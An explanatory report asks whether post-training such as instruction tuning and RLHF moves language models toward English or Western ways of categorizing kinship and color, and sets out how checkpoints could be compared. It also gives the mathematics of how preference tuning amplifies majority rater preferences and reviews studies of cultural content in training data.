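# Does post-training push language models toward one culture's conceptual categories?

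## What are conceptual categories, and what is post-training?

Languages group the same people and things differently. English has one word for a male sibling, *brother*, but in Korean the usual word for an older brother depends on the speaker's sex. According to the anthropologist Harkness's *Basic Kinship Terms* (2015), a man calls his older brother *hyŏng* and his older sister *nuna*, while a woman calls hers *oppa* and *ŏnni*. Triangle South Asia Consortium's *Family Relations* (2002), a web page for learners, lists five Hindi words where English has *uncle*: one each for a mother's brother, a mother's sister's husband, a father's older brother, a father's younger brother and a father's sister's husband.

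Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in many languages, so they pick up both the Korean and English ways of sorting siblings. Developers then turn the raw model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Post-training might move the model's categories toward those of English or those of Western societies.

An episode among Korean Protestants suggests what would be lost if a model always used the English distinction. Some of them proposed that all Korean Christians address one another as *hyŏngje-nim* ("brother") and *chamae-nim* ("sister"), which mark neither relative age nor the speaker's sex. Harkness, who sang in the choir of a large Presbyterian church, found that these terms generally created distance between people who were close and lowered the standing of people who were due some esteem. An assistant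 that used the plain word for "brother" in a Korean woman's note to her older brother would risk the same effect.

Sometimes the loss also makes the translated sentence false. Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*, asked Google Translate to translate "my sister is ten years older than me" from English into Javanese. Javanese has no general word for "sister", an absence linguists call a lexical gap. The program used *adhi*, which means "younger sibling", so the translation described a younger sibling ten years older than the speaker. *Mbakyu*, the Javanese word for an elder sister, would have been correct.

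### Categories and partitions

A conceptual category is a group of things that people treat as the same kind. Researchers cannot observe these groupings directly, so they mostly study the words that name them and ask which things each word covers. Semantic typology compares how languages divide a domain of meaning into words. Moore, Donelson and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic typology*, define the field a little more broadly, as the crosslinguistic study of semantic categorization. Koch, Koptjevskaja-Tamm and Vanhove (2007), in *Typological Approaches to lexical semantics*, quote a definition that covers every kind of sign and makes the study of words one branch, called lexical typology.

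A partition is the way a set of words divides a domain. Siblings are a convenient example because the domain is small. Three two-way differences matter: the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex, and which of them is older. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of sibling, which each language groups under its own words. The Arabic and Hungarian words below come from Khalilia and colleagues, and the Korean word for a younger sibling comes from *Kinship Terms*, part of the University of British Columbia's Korean course.

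| Kind of sibling | English | Arabic | Hungarian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's elder brother | brother | akh | báty | hyŏng |
| A woman's elder brother | brother | akh | báty | oppa |
| A man's elder sister | sister | ukht | nővér | nuna |
| A woman's elder sister | sister | ukht | nővér | ŏnni |
| A younger brother (of a man or a woman) | brother | akh | öcs | tongsaeng |
| A younger sister (of a man or a woman) | sister | ukht | húg | tongsaeng |

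Eight kinds of sibling can be grouped in 4,140 ways, but languages use very few of them. *The semantics of lexical typology* (Koptjevskaja-Tamm, Rakhilina and Vanhove) cites Nerlove and Romney's 1967 survey of 245 languages, in which only 12 of these groupings appeared in more than one language. The most common, with separate words for elder brother, elder sister, younger brother and younger sister, appeared in 78 languages. The English grouping, with one word for brother and one for sister, appeared in 21, less than a tenth of the sample.

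Other domains show the same mixture of variety and constraint. *Looking forward* (2025) reviews work on color, kinship, pronouns and tense, and reports that languages divide these domains differently but tend to do so efficiently, given what their speakers need to communicate. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compares 81 languages and finds that meanings differ more between more distantly related languages, but that shared constraints also shape them. Where most languages put a boundary in the same place, a language model's agreement with English is not evidence of a bias toward English.

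To compare how languages partition a domain, linguists usually show speakers of each language the same set of pictures, objects or color chips and ask for names. The best-known set is a chart of color chips arranged in 8 steps of brightness by 40 of hue. Moore and colleagues warn that the researcher may build one culture's distinctions into the set, and that a word's meaning may extend well beyond the items it names there. For example, a chart of siblings would show that a Korean woman calls her older brother *oppa*, but it would miss the word's use for men outside the family. One Sunday a young soprano greeted Harkness, an American unrelated to her, by his first name, and a fellow singer jokingly told her to bow and call him *oppa*.

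### Words, concepts and values

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish the words of a language, the concepts of its speakers and the values of their society. Speakers can have a concept that their language has no word for. Khalkha Mongolian uses *gar* for both the hand and the arm, but Mongolians can presumably tell the two apart. English speakers know which of their brothers are older, though the word "brother" does not specify it. A language can also have words for a distinction without always requiring speakers to make it. Korean speakers normally mark relative age when they address siblings, but Harkness notes that *hyŏngje* is the everyday neutral word in a question such as "how many siblings do you have?" The UBC course overstates this by teaching that Koreans cannot speak of their siblings without specifying relative age.

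Vocabulary is somewhat indirect evidence about concepts. In *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science*, Blasi, Henrich and colleagues (2022) accept that people can think of meanings for which their language has no word. They add that in a handful of domains, such as exact large numbers, people without the words seem to have only a vague grasp of the meaning, if any. They also cite evidence that English speakers remember a sibling's sex, which the English words encode, better than whether the sibling is older or younger. A language model's words are indirect evidence too, because it may write *brother* while its internal computations still carry the information about who is older.

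Values, which concern how to live, are even further removed from conceptual categories. Two people with identical vocabularies can disagree about whether younger people should defer to older ones. The singer who joked about *oppa* had full command of the Korean terms, but five years later he told Harkness that he had come to see the importance of calling fellow Christians simply "brother" and "sister," and complained that people in Korea cared too much about titles.

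"English-centric" and "Western" therefore describe different things. A model is English-centric if it follows English distinctions whatever language it is using. It has a Western lean if its answers or norms are close to those of Western societies. Hungary, for example, is a European country, but its language separates elder from younger brothers where English does not. A model that stopped distinguishing *báty* (elder brother) from *öcs* (younger brother) would become more English-centric but no more Western. Arabic has one general word for a brother, *akh*, though some dialects add words for relative age. Using *akh* for brothers of any age is therefore normal in Arabic and is not evidence that a model is English-centric.

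English also doesn't belong to one culture. Blasi and colleagues count more than 75 countries and territories where it is the official or dominant language, each with its own political and cultural history. Psychologists already used the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) to describe their reliance on Western subjects. In *WEIRD languages have misled us, too*, Majid and Levinson (2010) argued that researchers had made a separate mistake by projecting assumptions from English and other familiar languages onto other languages. Blasi and colleagues apply that criticism to English in particular, which in their view reflects "only one way of partitioning meaning".

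The two biases may well occur together, because people pass on a language along with norms, institutions and religious practices, which makes their effects hard to separate. The evidence for each is still different. A survey showing that a model's opinions on divorce match those of Americans is relevant to whether the model leans Western, but it doesn't show how the model would divide up colors in Korean.

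### How an assistant is made

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this text as usually coming from web crawls, books or articles. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Whatever the writer wrote next counts as the right answer, and nobody judges whether it was true, polite or well put. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

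Everything after this is post-training. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, divides it into supervised tuning, which teaches form; preference tuning, which teaches taste; and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which teaches judgment against a program. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well.

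The usual first step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers assemble pairs of requests and good answers, and the model learns to produce the answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on different text. The model learns from whoever wrote the example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that paid labelers wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that these labelers were not representative and that almost all of the data was in English. Another model can also write the answers, and Verma devotes a chapter to turning records of Claude's work into training data.

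Preference tuning comes next. It trains the model toward answers that a judge preferred to other answers, and three abbreviations cover most of it.

- **RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people who compare or rank a model's answers. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
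- **RLAIF**, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human judges with a model. The preferences are therefore synthetic, although people choose the judging model and may write the principles it applies.
- **DPO**, direct preference optimization, trains the language model straight on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model generates no fresh answers during the training.

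These labels overlap. RLHF and RLAIF indicate whether humans or an AI judged the responses, while DPO is a method of learning from those judgments. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) lists several models as RLAIF with DPO. For a question about culture, the judge probably matters more than the method, since a model can learn the judge's preference for one way of wording things.

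Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The program might run a unit test on code, compare a mathematical answer with the known result, or confirm that a reply follows a formatting instruction. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method over RLHF because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, which would have added noise. No human or AI judge compares the wording of answers at this stage, so any effect on how the model categorizes siblings or colors would be a side effect.

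Studies that compare models before and after post-training can cover different stages of it. Murthy and colleagues compare five pairs of "non-aligned" and "aligned" models. In four of the pairs, the non-aligned model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the study mostly tests the effects of preference tuning. Only one pair starts from a base model. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of every stage, so it cannot show which stage caused a difference.

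### The question in three parts

Suppose a researcher asks a base model and the finished assistant trained from it the same questions in Korean. Post-training could have made three kinds of difference.

One possible change is a shift toward English. The assistant may divide siblings or colors into categories closer to English speakers' than the base model's were. The direction of the shift matters, because if the model's answers in Korean moved closer to those of Korean speakers, post-training would have improved its Korean.

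A model's answers may also have become less varied after post-training. Speakers of one language don't all have the same categories. For example, they may associate different colors with the word *chalk*. Murthy and colleagues call this variation among individuals conceptual diversity. A model that always gives the most common Korean answer has lost this diversity without moving closer to English categories. This narrowing could still harm less common categories in any language.

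Post-training may have changed which categories a model uses by default, or it may have made other categories harder to elicit. Default behavior is what the model does when the prompt names no culture or point of view. Steerability is how well it adopts another perspective or set of categories when told to. For example, an assistant might write *brother* by default but switch to *hyŏng* or *oppa* as soon as the user asks for the word a Korean would use. The user then needs to add only one sentence, but has to know to add it. If the assistant still ignores relative age after a plain instruction, the user can't correct it this way.

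To answer any of these questions, a study has to examine the model both before and after post-training. An assistant that sorts Korean siblings into English categories may have learned to do so in pretraining, from translated web pages or from the large amount of English text. In that case, post-training did not cause it.

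## How could one tell that post-training had moved a model's categories?

The most direct test would compare checkpoints of one model, which are copies that developers save during training. Researchers could ask each checkpoint to name the same colors or relatives in many languages. If post-training had made the model more English-centric, its answers in Russian or Korean would move away from native speakers' answers and toward the English distinctions.

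Two studies of color each did part of this. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but asked for color names only in English. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, questioned GPT models in English and Russian, but did not compare any model before and after tuning.

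### The ideal test

A complete test would have five steps.

1. Take four checkpoints of one model: the base model, the model after instruction tuning, the model after preference tuning, and the finished assistant. A difference between two neighboring checkpoints comes from the stage between them.
2. Choose a fixed set of stimuli, such as the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey. A text-only model receives each chip as numbers, for example the hex code that web pages use for a color.
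3. Have native speakers write the question in each language. Ask each checkpoint about one chip at a time, in random order, and repeat the whole round several times.
4. Record the most frequent name for each chip. Together these names are the checkpoint's partition in that language.
5. Ask native speakers of the language, and speakers of English, to name the same chips. Measure how far the checkpoint's partition is from each of theirs.

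Researchers would also have to check the base model's training data, because developers sometimes add instruction data before post-training officially begins. Imel and Zaslavsky note that the second stage of pretraining for the open model Olmo 2 32B included such data. A checkpoint from before that stage would be a cleaner baseline.

A test could distinguish a shift toward English categories from a shrinking vocabulary by including some languages that make more color distinctions than English and some that make fewer. Russian has two basic words for blue, *goluboj* (light blue) and *sinij* (dark blue), so a shift toward English would merge two categories, but a model that used fewer color words might merge them as well. In a language with one word for both green and blue, a shift toward English would split a category, which a shrinking vocabulary could not explain.

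### Measuring the distance between partitions

Suppose the test uses only eight chips. English speakers call four of them green and four blue. Russian speakers call the same four green (*zelënyj*) and divide the rest into two *goluboj* and two *sinij*. Imel and Zaslavsky compare partitions like these by their normalized information distance:

NID(X, Y) = 1 − I(X;Y) / max(H(X), H(Y))

X and Y are the two partitions. H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain someone would be about the name of a chip picked at random. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the terms, where *p* is the share of the chips that a term covers. English has two terms that each cover half the chips, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. For Russian it is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 =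 1.5 bits.

I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the part of this uncertainty that disappears when someone learns the chip's name in the other partition. A chip's Russian name determines its English name, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit of the English partition. But the English name *blue* leaves open whether the chip is *goluboj* or *sinij*. The formula therefore divides by the larger of the two entropies, which gives a distance of 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33. Dividing by the smaller one would give 0, as if the two partitions were identical.

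The scale runs from 0 for identical partitions to 1 for statistically independent ones. *Hierarchical Clustering Based on Mutual Information* proves that the quantity is a metric. Like ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two partitions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, recommend it as the general-purpose choice among information-theoretic measures.

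Now suppose that a base model, prompted in Russian, uses all three terms exactly as Russian speakers do. Its distance is 0 from Russian and 0.33 from English. After tuning, it calls all four blue chips *sinij*, and its distance becomes 0.33 from Russian and 0 from English.

A common alternative is the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of chips that two partitions agree on, either by grouping them together or by separating them, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Identical partitions score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0. The table shows both measures for four possible sets of answers to the Russian prompt.

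| Model's answers | Distance from Russian | Distance from English | Rand index with Russian | Rand index with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, *goluboj* and *sinij*, as in Russian | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Green and a single blue | 0.33 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| The same word for every chip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A different word for every chip | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why the correction for chance matters. A model that gives every chip its own name has not grouped anything, yet its uncorrected distance from Russian is only 0.50. Vinh and colleagues stress this correction when there are few items and many categories, and note that normalized information distance can also be corrected for chance.

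Neither measure depends on which word the model uses for each group of chips. A model that called the light chips *sinij* and the dark ones *goluboj* would match the Russian partition perfectly but misname every blue chip, so researchers should also check the names.

We shouldn't expect a perfect score, because even groups of people who share a language don't name colors identically. Marjieh and colleagues compared their online sample of 103 English speakers with an earlier laboratory sample and found an adjusted Rand index of 0.73 to 0.75. A model that reached this level would agree with one group of speakers about as well as another group does.

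### Changes that only look like a shift

Base models often fail to answer in the form that the test requires, so the researcher has no name to record. A little tuning largely fixes this. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) reports that training on one example per task raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 27% to 97%. The exact-match score rose from about 13% to 43%, though one example can hardly have taught the model much about each task's subject.

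Imel and Zaslavsky ran into this problem. They repeated each prompt up to ten times until the model gave an allowed color name, but only one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, produced usable output. They therefore compared the probabilities that each open-weight model assigned to the allowed names. This method always yields an answer, even from a model with no stable categories, and many of the base models' partitions had no coherent structure.

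Researchers can also put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) does this because base models cannot solve some complex tasks without examples. It still calls a direct comparison of scores unfair, since tuned models have learned from far more examples. In a color test, the examples could also teach the distinction under study, as a pale blue chip labeled *goluboj* would. Examples that name shapes would show the format without this risk.

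The rules for extracting answers can create differences that don't come from the models. If a tuned model replies that a chip is "*goluboj*, not *sinij*" and a program keeps the last color word, it will record the wrong name. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) recommends that researchers report results from several graders and document how they sampled and extracted the answers.

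Even when the format is controlled for, a tuned model may be better at the task. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of base and tuned models on 94 tasks about real-world statistics. In every pair, the tuned model did at least as well overall as the base model, although tuning lowered performance on some individual tasks.

Such a gain can look like a move toward English. Suppose a base model answers *zelënyj* for every chip, and after tuning it names all eight as Russian speakers do. Its distance from English falls from 1 to 0.33, so a study that measured only that distance would report a large shift toward English, even though the model now matches Russian speakers exactly. Measuring the distance from Russian as well avoids this mistake, because that distance also falls here but would rise in a true shift toward English.

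If this base model had instead learned to use *zelënyj* and a single word for blue, both distances would again have fallen, to 0.33 from Russian and 0 from English. The finished model would have been English-centric, but nobody could say that tuning had moved its categories, because the base model showed none in the test. The comparison only works if the base model produces a coherent partition before tuning.

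The list of allowed answers can impose categories too. *Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who named colors freely showed a clear turquoise category. When the experimenters allowed only 11 basic terms, that category disappeared, split between green and blue. Imel and Zaslavsky supplied 14 English terms, which suited a study of English. A word-for-word Russian translation of their list would have only one term for blue, so every model would seem to have merged *goluboj* with *sinij*.

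Marjieh and colleagues avoided this by asking GPT-4 for 15 basic colors separately in each language and using its lists. For comparing checkpoints, a list from native speakers would be safer, since a model that had stopped using a word might also leave it off its own list.

Translating the question raises a similar difficulty. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, point out that no single Russian word covers everything English speakers call blue, so their title has no adequate Russian translation. Someone who translates "Is this chip blue?" has to pick *sinij* (dark blue) or *goluboj* (light blue). If they pick *sinij*, a model that correctly answers "no" for a pale blue chip would seem to deny that the chip is blue.

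Multiple-choice questions and free writing can also give different results, for kin terms as well as colors. A list that contains *goluboj* supplies the word, so a model might choose it there but still write *sinij* for a pale sky in a story. Free writing is better evidence of default behavior, and choosing from a list is closer to a test of steerability.

These measurements are less reliable when the set of items is small. In the eight-chip example, suppose a model uses the three Russian terms correctly except that it calls one *goluboj* chip *sinij*. Its distance from Russian rises from 0 to 0.23 and its distance from English falls from 0.33 to 0.29, so a single error looks like a shift toward English. One error hardly matters with 330 chips, but there are only eight kinds of sibling, and many languages have just a few words for them. Researchers would need to vary the sentences, repeat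 each question, and report how much the distances change between rounds.

### Do people with different color words see differently?

Post-training might clearly change how a model names things without changing its categories. Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether people whose languages divide colors differently also perceive colors differently.

Winawer and colleagues tested this with Russian and English speakers. Participants saw three blue squares and had to say, as quickly as possible, which of the bottom two matched the one on top. When the colors were close together, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster if the two choices fell on opposite sides of the *goluboj*/*sinij* boundary than if both had the same name. The advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits, which occupied their capacity for language, but persisted when they had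 to remember a spatial pattern. English speakers showed no such advantage in any condition.

Yet when the experimenters asked the English speakers to sort the same squares into light blue and dark blue, they put the boundary in almost the same place as the Russian speakers. A language model that has to choose between two labels might likewise draw a boundary it doesn't normally use.

Later work has weakened the case for an effect on perception. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the task with more trials per color pair. They found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, although Russian speakers did show one between *goluboj* and green. They suggest that the earlier result may have come from slow responses to dark colors. Two dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background,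 and the Russian participants in the original study were slower overall. Their experiment was not an exact copy, since their monitor could reproduce only 15 of the 20 original blues and the Russian speakers they compared with English speakers were all at least bilingual.

The boundary also moved toward lighter shades when people saw light blues more often. A model that can see its earlier answers might shift its boundary in a similar way, which is a reason to ask about each chip in a fresh prompt.

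A much larger study, *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), also found no effect. It tested 3,912 people with 80 native languages between them, 16 of which have separate words for lighter and darker blues. Participants saw a grid of blue tiles with the middle one missing and quickly chose which of two tiles completed it. Speakers of those 16 languages did not differ significantly from the others in speed or accuracy.

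This null result deserves considerable weight because earlier studies were mostly small. Kapelle and Flecken reviewed 72 experimental papers on language and color perception, of which only 14 compared speakers of different languages. Most papers did not report statistical power, and journals may have left null results unpublished. The task matters too. Blocking access to color words removed category effects more consistently when participants had to hold colors in memory than when they could see everything at once, as in the grid game. Color words probably help people in some tasks, but the evidence that they change how people see blue is weak.

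### Looking beyond a model's words

A language model's color words are at least as uncertain a guide to its other categories. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 divided the same hex codes differently in Russian and English. They suggest that the language of the prompt may change how the model represents the colors, or that the model may apply different names to the same representation.

Similarity ratings could help decide between these. Researchers would ask the model, in each language, how alike two blues are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rated pairs that straddle the *goluboj*/*sinij* boundary as less alike in Russian, but rated equally distant pairs within one category the same in both languages, the difference would extend beyond naming. Repeating the comparison before and after post-training could then show whether post-training had weakened that difference.

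Similarity ratings also seem to depend less than color naming on how the researcher describes the color. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when Marjieh and colleagues used hex codes. When they switched to other color coordinate systems, its ratings still predicted human judgments, but its color naming got worse. A model can therefore fail a naming test because it doesn't recognize the notation, even though its ratings still reflect which colors are close.

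But a model may use color names when it rates similarity. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hex codes with English color terms, GPT-4's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.79. When asked to explain its ratings, it used *blue* in 49% of its explanations and *green* in 42%. Psychologists have a similar worry about people, who may call two colors alike because they use the same name for both.

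Internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the model, are especially useful for studying base models because they provide evidence even when the model doesn't give a well-formed answer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether a chip is *goluboj* or *sinij*. A successful probe would be weak evidence of a category, because the numbers in the prompt already specify how light the color is. Activity that changes sharply at the Russian boundary and only gradually on either side of it would be stronger evidence. Researchers would still have to alter the activity and see whether the model's answers changed, since the activity can contain information that doesn't affect the answers.

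In principle, learning names can reshape such representations. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares a brain-like network trained with Russian-style color labels with a version that learned from perception alone. Shades of green, which had the same label, shared an average of about 16 neurons in the network trained with labels, compared with about 6 in the other version. The network trained with labels also had slightly more neurons unique to single shades of blue, about 29 compared with 26. This network is not a language model, and the result doesn't show that post-training has a similar effect on one.

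The three kinds of evidence are most useful together. If a tuned model named colors more as English does, but its ratings and internal activity still separated the two blues, a short instruction might well be enough to make it use *goluboj* again. If all three had changed, the distinction would probably be much harder for users to recover.

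## Why might post-training favour one culture's categories?

Preference tuning is the easiest stage of post-training to analyze, because its goal has an exact mathematical solution. The solution shows how a slight preference among raters can make the model produce the preferred option almost every time, and when tuning should leave the model's use of a category unchanged.

### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

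Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the goal of RLHF as a reward minus a penalty. For a single prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximizes:

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.
- **π_base(y | x)** is the same probability for the model that preference tuning starts from. Despite the name, this model has usually been through instruction tuning already.
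- **r(x, y)** is the score that the reward model gives the answer, averaged over the answers the model would produce.
- **KL**, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the same answers. It is 0 when the two models give every answer equally often, and it grows as they drift apart.
- **β** controls how much the penalty counts. A larger β means a weaker tie to the starting model. Many papers use the reciprocal, so a small β there is a large one here.

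The best possible π is:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two wordings, A and B, so the tuned odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(β × (r_A − r_B)).

The reward model learns the gap r_A − r_B from raters' choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer A with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). If 55 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The table shows how often the tuned model would use A if it used both wordings equally often before tuning.

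| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51 of 100 | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 77% |
| 55 of 100 | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. A strong starting habit can still be overcome, but this takes a larger β. If the model used A 10% of the time before tuning, tuning on the raters' 55-to-45 preference for A would raise that to 45% at β = 10 and to 98% at β = 30.

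When raters split evenly, the gap is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so the starting odds don't change. A model that called a pale chip *goluboj* nine times out of ten would keep doing so. Preference tuning should therefore not directly move categories on which raters have no preference. Few people who rate chatbot answers are likely to care about the boundary between two blues.

Indirect effects are still possible, because raters judge whole answers. Suppose Korean answers with the neutral word *hyŏngje* also tend to be shorter, and raters like short answers. Tuning would then make *hyŏngje* more common even though no rater preferred the word itself. The reward model can also misjudge what raters prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several stylistic features and found that a preference model's choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. It traced such biases to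 small artifacts in the training data that the model had magnified.

Chance could create gaps too. A hundred raters with no preference would split 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time. But these gaps would go against English distinctions as often as they favoured them, so they would add noise without causing a consistent drift.

Real training may also miss the exact solution. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model to invent people and rewarded every correctly formatted answer equally, whatever name, city or job it contained. DPO still narrowed the model's choices. The researchers also point out that without the KL penalty, a model could settle on one of several equally good answers without losing any reward. A developer who drops the penalty therefore loses the protection that equal rewards would otherwise give.

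### Majorities among the raters

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyzes the same solution with social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences into one decision. If a share p of the raters prefers an answer, its probability after tuning is proportional to π_base × p^β. The paper gives a usual range for β of 10 to 100 in the notation used here. The model then gives the answer preferred by an 80% majority at least 99.9999% of the time, compared with 80% under proportional representation.

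For example, some Arabic dialects have words that mark a brother's relative age, in addition to the general *akh* ("brother"). If speakers of those dialects made up a fifth of the Arabic raters and preferred their own words, the tuned model would almost never use those words. It would then group brothers as English does, even though no English speaker had influenced the result.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to synonyms, and expect a tuned model to use one word of a pair nearly always, even if people have no strong preference between them. Their formula predicts this only if people have at least a slight preference. At β = 100, a 51 to 49 split in people's preferences makes the model use the preferred word 98% of the time, but with an exactly even split, tuning doesn't change how often it uses each word.

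The KL penalty keeps the model close to answers that the starting model was likely to give, and it also keeps the answers varied. The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each effect its own weight, so developers can increase variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point. With the variety weight set to 1, the model represents the raters' preferences proportionally, apart from the influence of the starting model.

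In all nine comparisons on a small Mistral model, this method balanced variety and quality better than DPO with more random sampling. Too much variety lowered quality, and the best results came from settings between standard tuning and full proportionality. Some overweighting of the majority can even help. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that is probably error. Whether amplifying the majority does harm therefore depends on whether the minority are raters who made mistakes or people who differ in some real way, such as speakers of another dialect.

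The remedy has a drawback for conceptual categories because its formula flattens the starting model's own odds, even where raters have no preference. If the variety weight is twice the other weight, the method takes the square root of those odds, so a model that used *goluboj* nine times out of ten would use it only three times out of four. The method would preserve disagreements among raters but blur distinctions that no rater had considered.

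Dierking and colleagues tested amplification with reward models they trained themselves. Each question offered two reasonable choices about everyday values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. At the strongest setting, the tuned model took the favored side on 92% of new questions when the preference labels were unanimous, 93% when they were split 75 to 25, and 70% when the split was 55 to 45.

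A three-to-one majority had the same effect as a unanimous one. The slim majority had less effect than the worked example suggests, because the reward models trained on it learned a typical gap of at most 0.01 instead of 0.20. At β = 10, a gap of 0.01 raises a probability of 50% to only about 52%. The experiment studied post-training directly, but it tested values rather than categories, and its minority labels were flipped at random and didn't represent a group's consistent view.

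### What the training data leaves out

In instruction tuning, the example answers alone determine which distinctions the model is trained to make, because no one votes on answers. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Cohere Labs, measured how much of the data at each training stage concerns any culture.

Command A, a language model, labelled 5.6 million items from ten datasets. It recorded each item's subject, the task, any place the item was about, and whether it involved culture. Culture could mean factual knowledge, social dynamics, preferences or bias, or more general topics such as food, holidays and translation. A separate program identified each item's language. The labels were based on the whole text for pretraining data but only on the prompts for post-training data, on the assumption that a prompt about culture would get an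 answer about culture.

| Stage | Dataset | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct SFT | 12.1% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues' figures show a higher share in the preference data than in the instruction data, although they describe a consistent decline and place the preference data lower. The large drop comes right after pretraining. Much of it reflects the choice of subjects, since mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction items and 89% of the reasoning items. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88% in pretraining to 49% in instruction tuning and 36% in preference tuning.

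The comparison probably exaggerates the fall. A web page is usually longer than a prompt, so it has more chances to mention a festival or a city. The pretraining sample also included 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, which is not the usual mix in pretraining. What people ask AI models may be a fairer baseline. In ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with AI models, 24% of items had cultural content, about twice the share in the instruction data.

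The culture labels are also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among human labelers ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language, and the model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. These labels are good enough to show a fall from 65% to 12%, but not to rank datasets that differ by a few points. Labels for places were much more reliable.

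The remaining places include many outside the West. India was the most frequent in both the pretraining and the instruction data, and China and the United States were also in the top ten of both. Asian and European places dominated the pretraining sample, whose top 50 included only one place each from Africa, North America and South America. The instruction data covered a wider spread of places but still had little from South America. Within English texts about culture, the United States accounted for 18% and India for 8%. But a text labelled as being about one culture can still use another's distinctions. For example, an English article about an Indian wedding can call all the bride's uncles *uncle*, even if her family uses different words for them.

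Adding languages partly solved the problem. As Sahu and colleagues added languages, the number of places in the data kept rising, but the share of cultural content leveled off. Translation without local adaptation added no cultural variety. How people collected the data mattered more. In the Aya Dataset, written by a multilingual community, 68% of items had cultural content.

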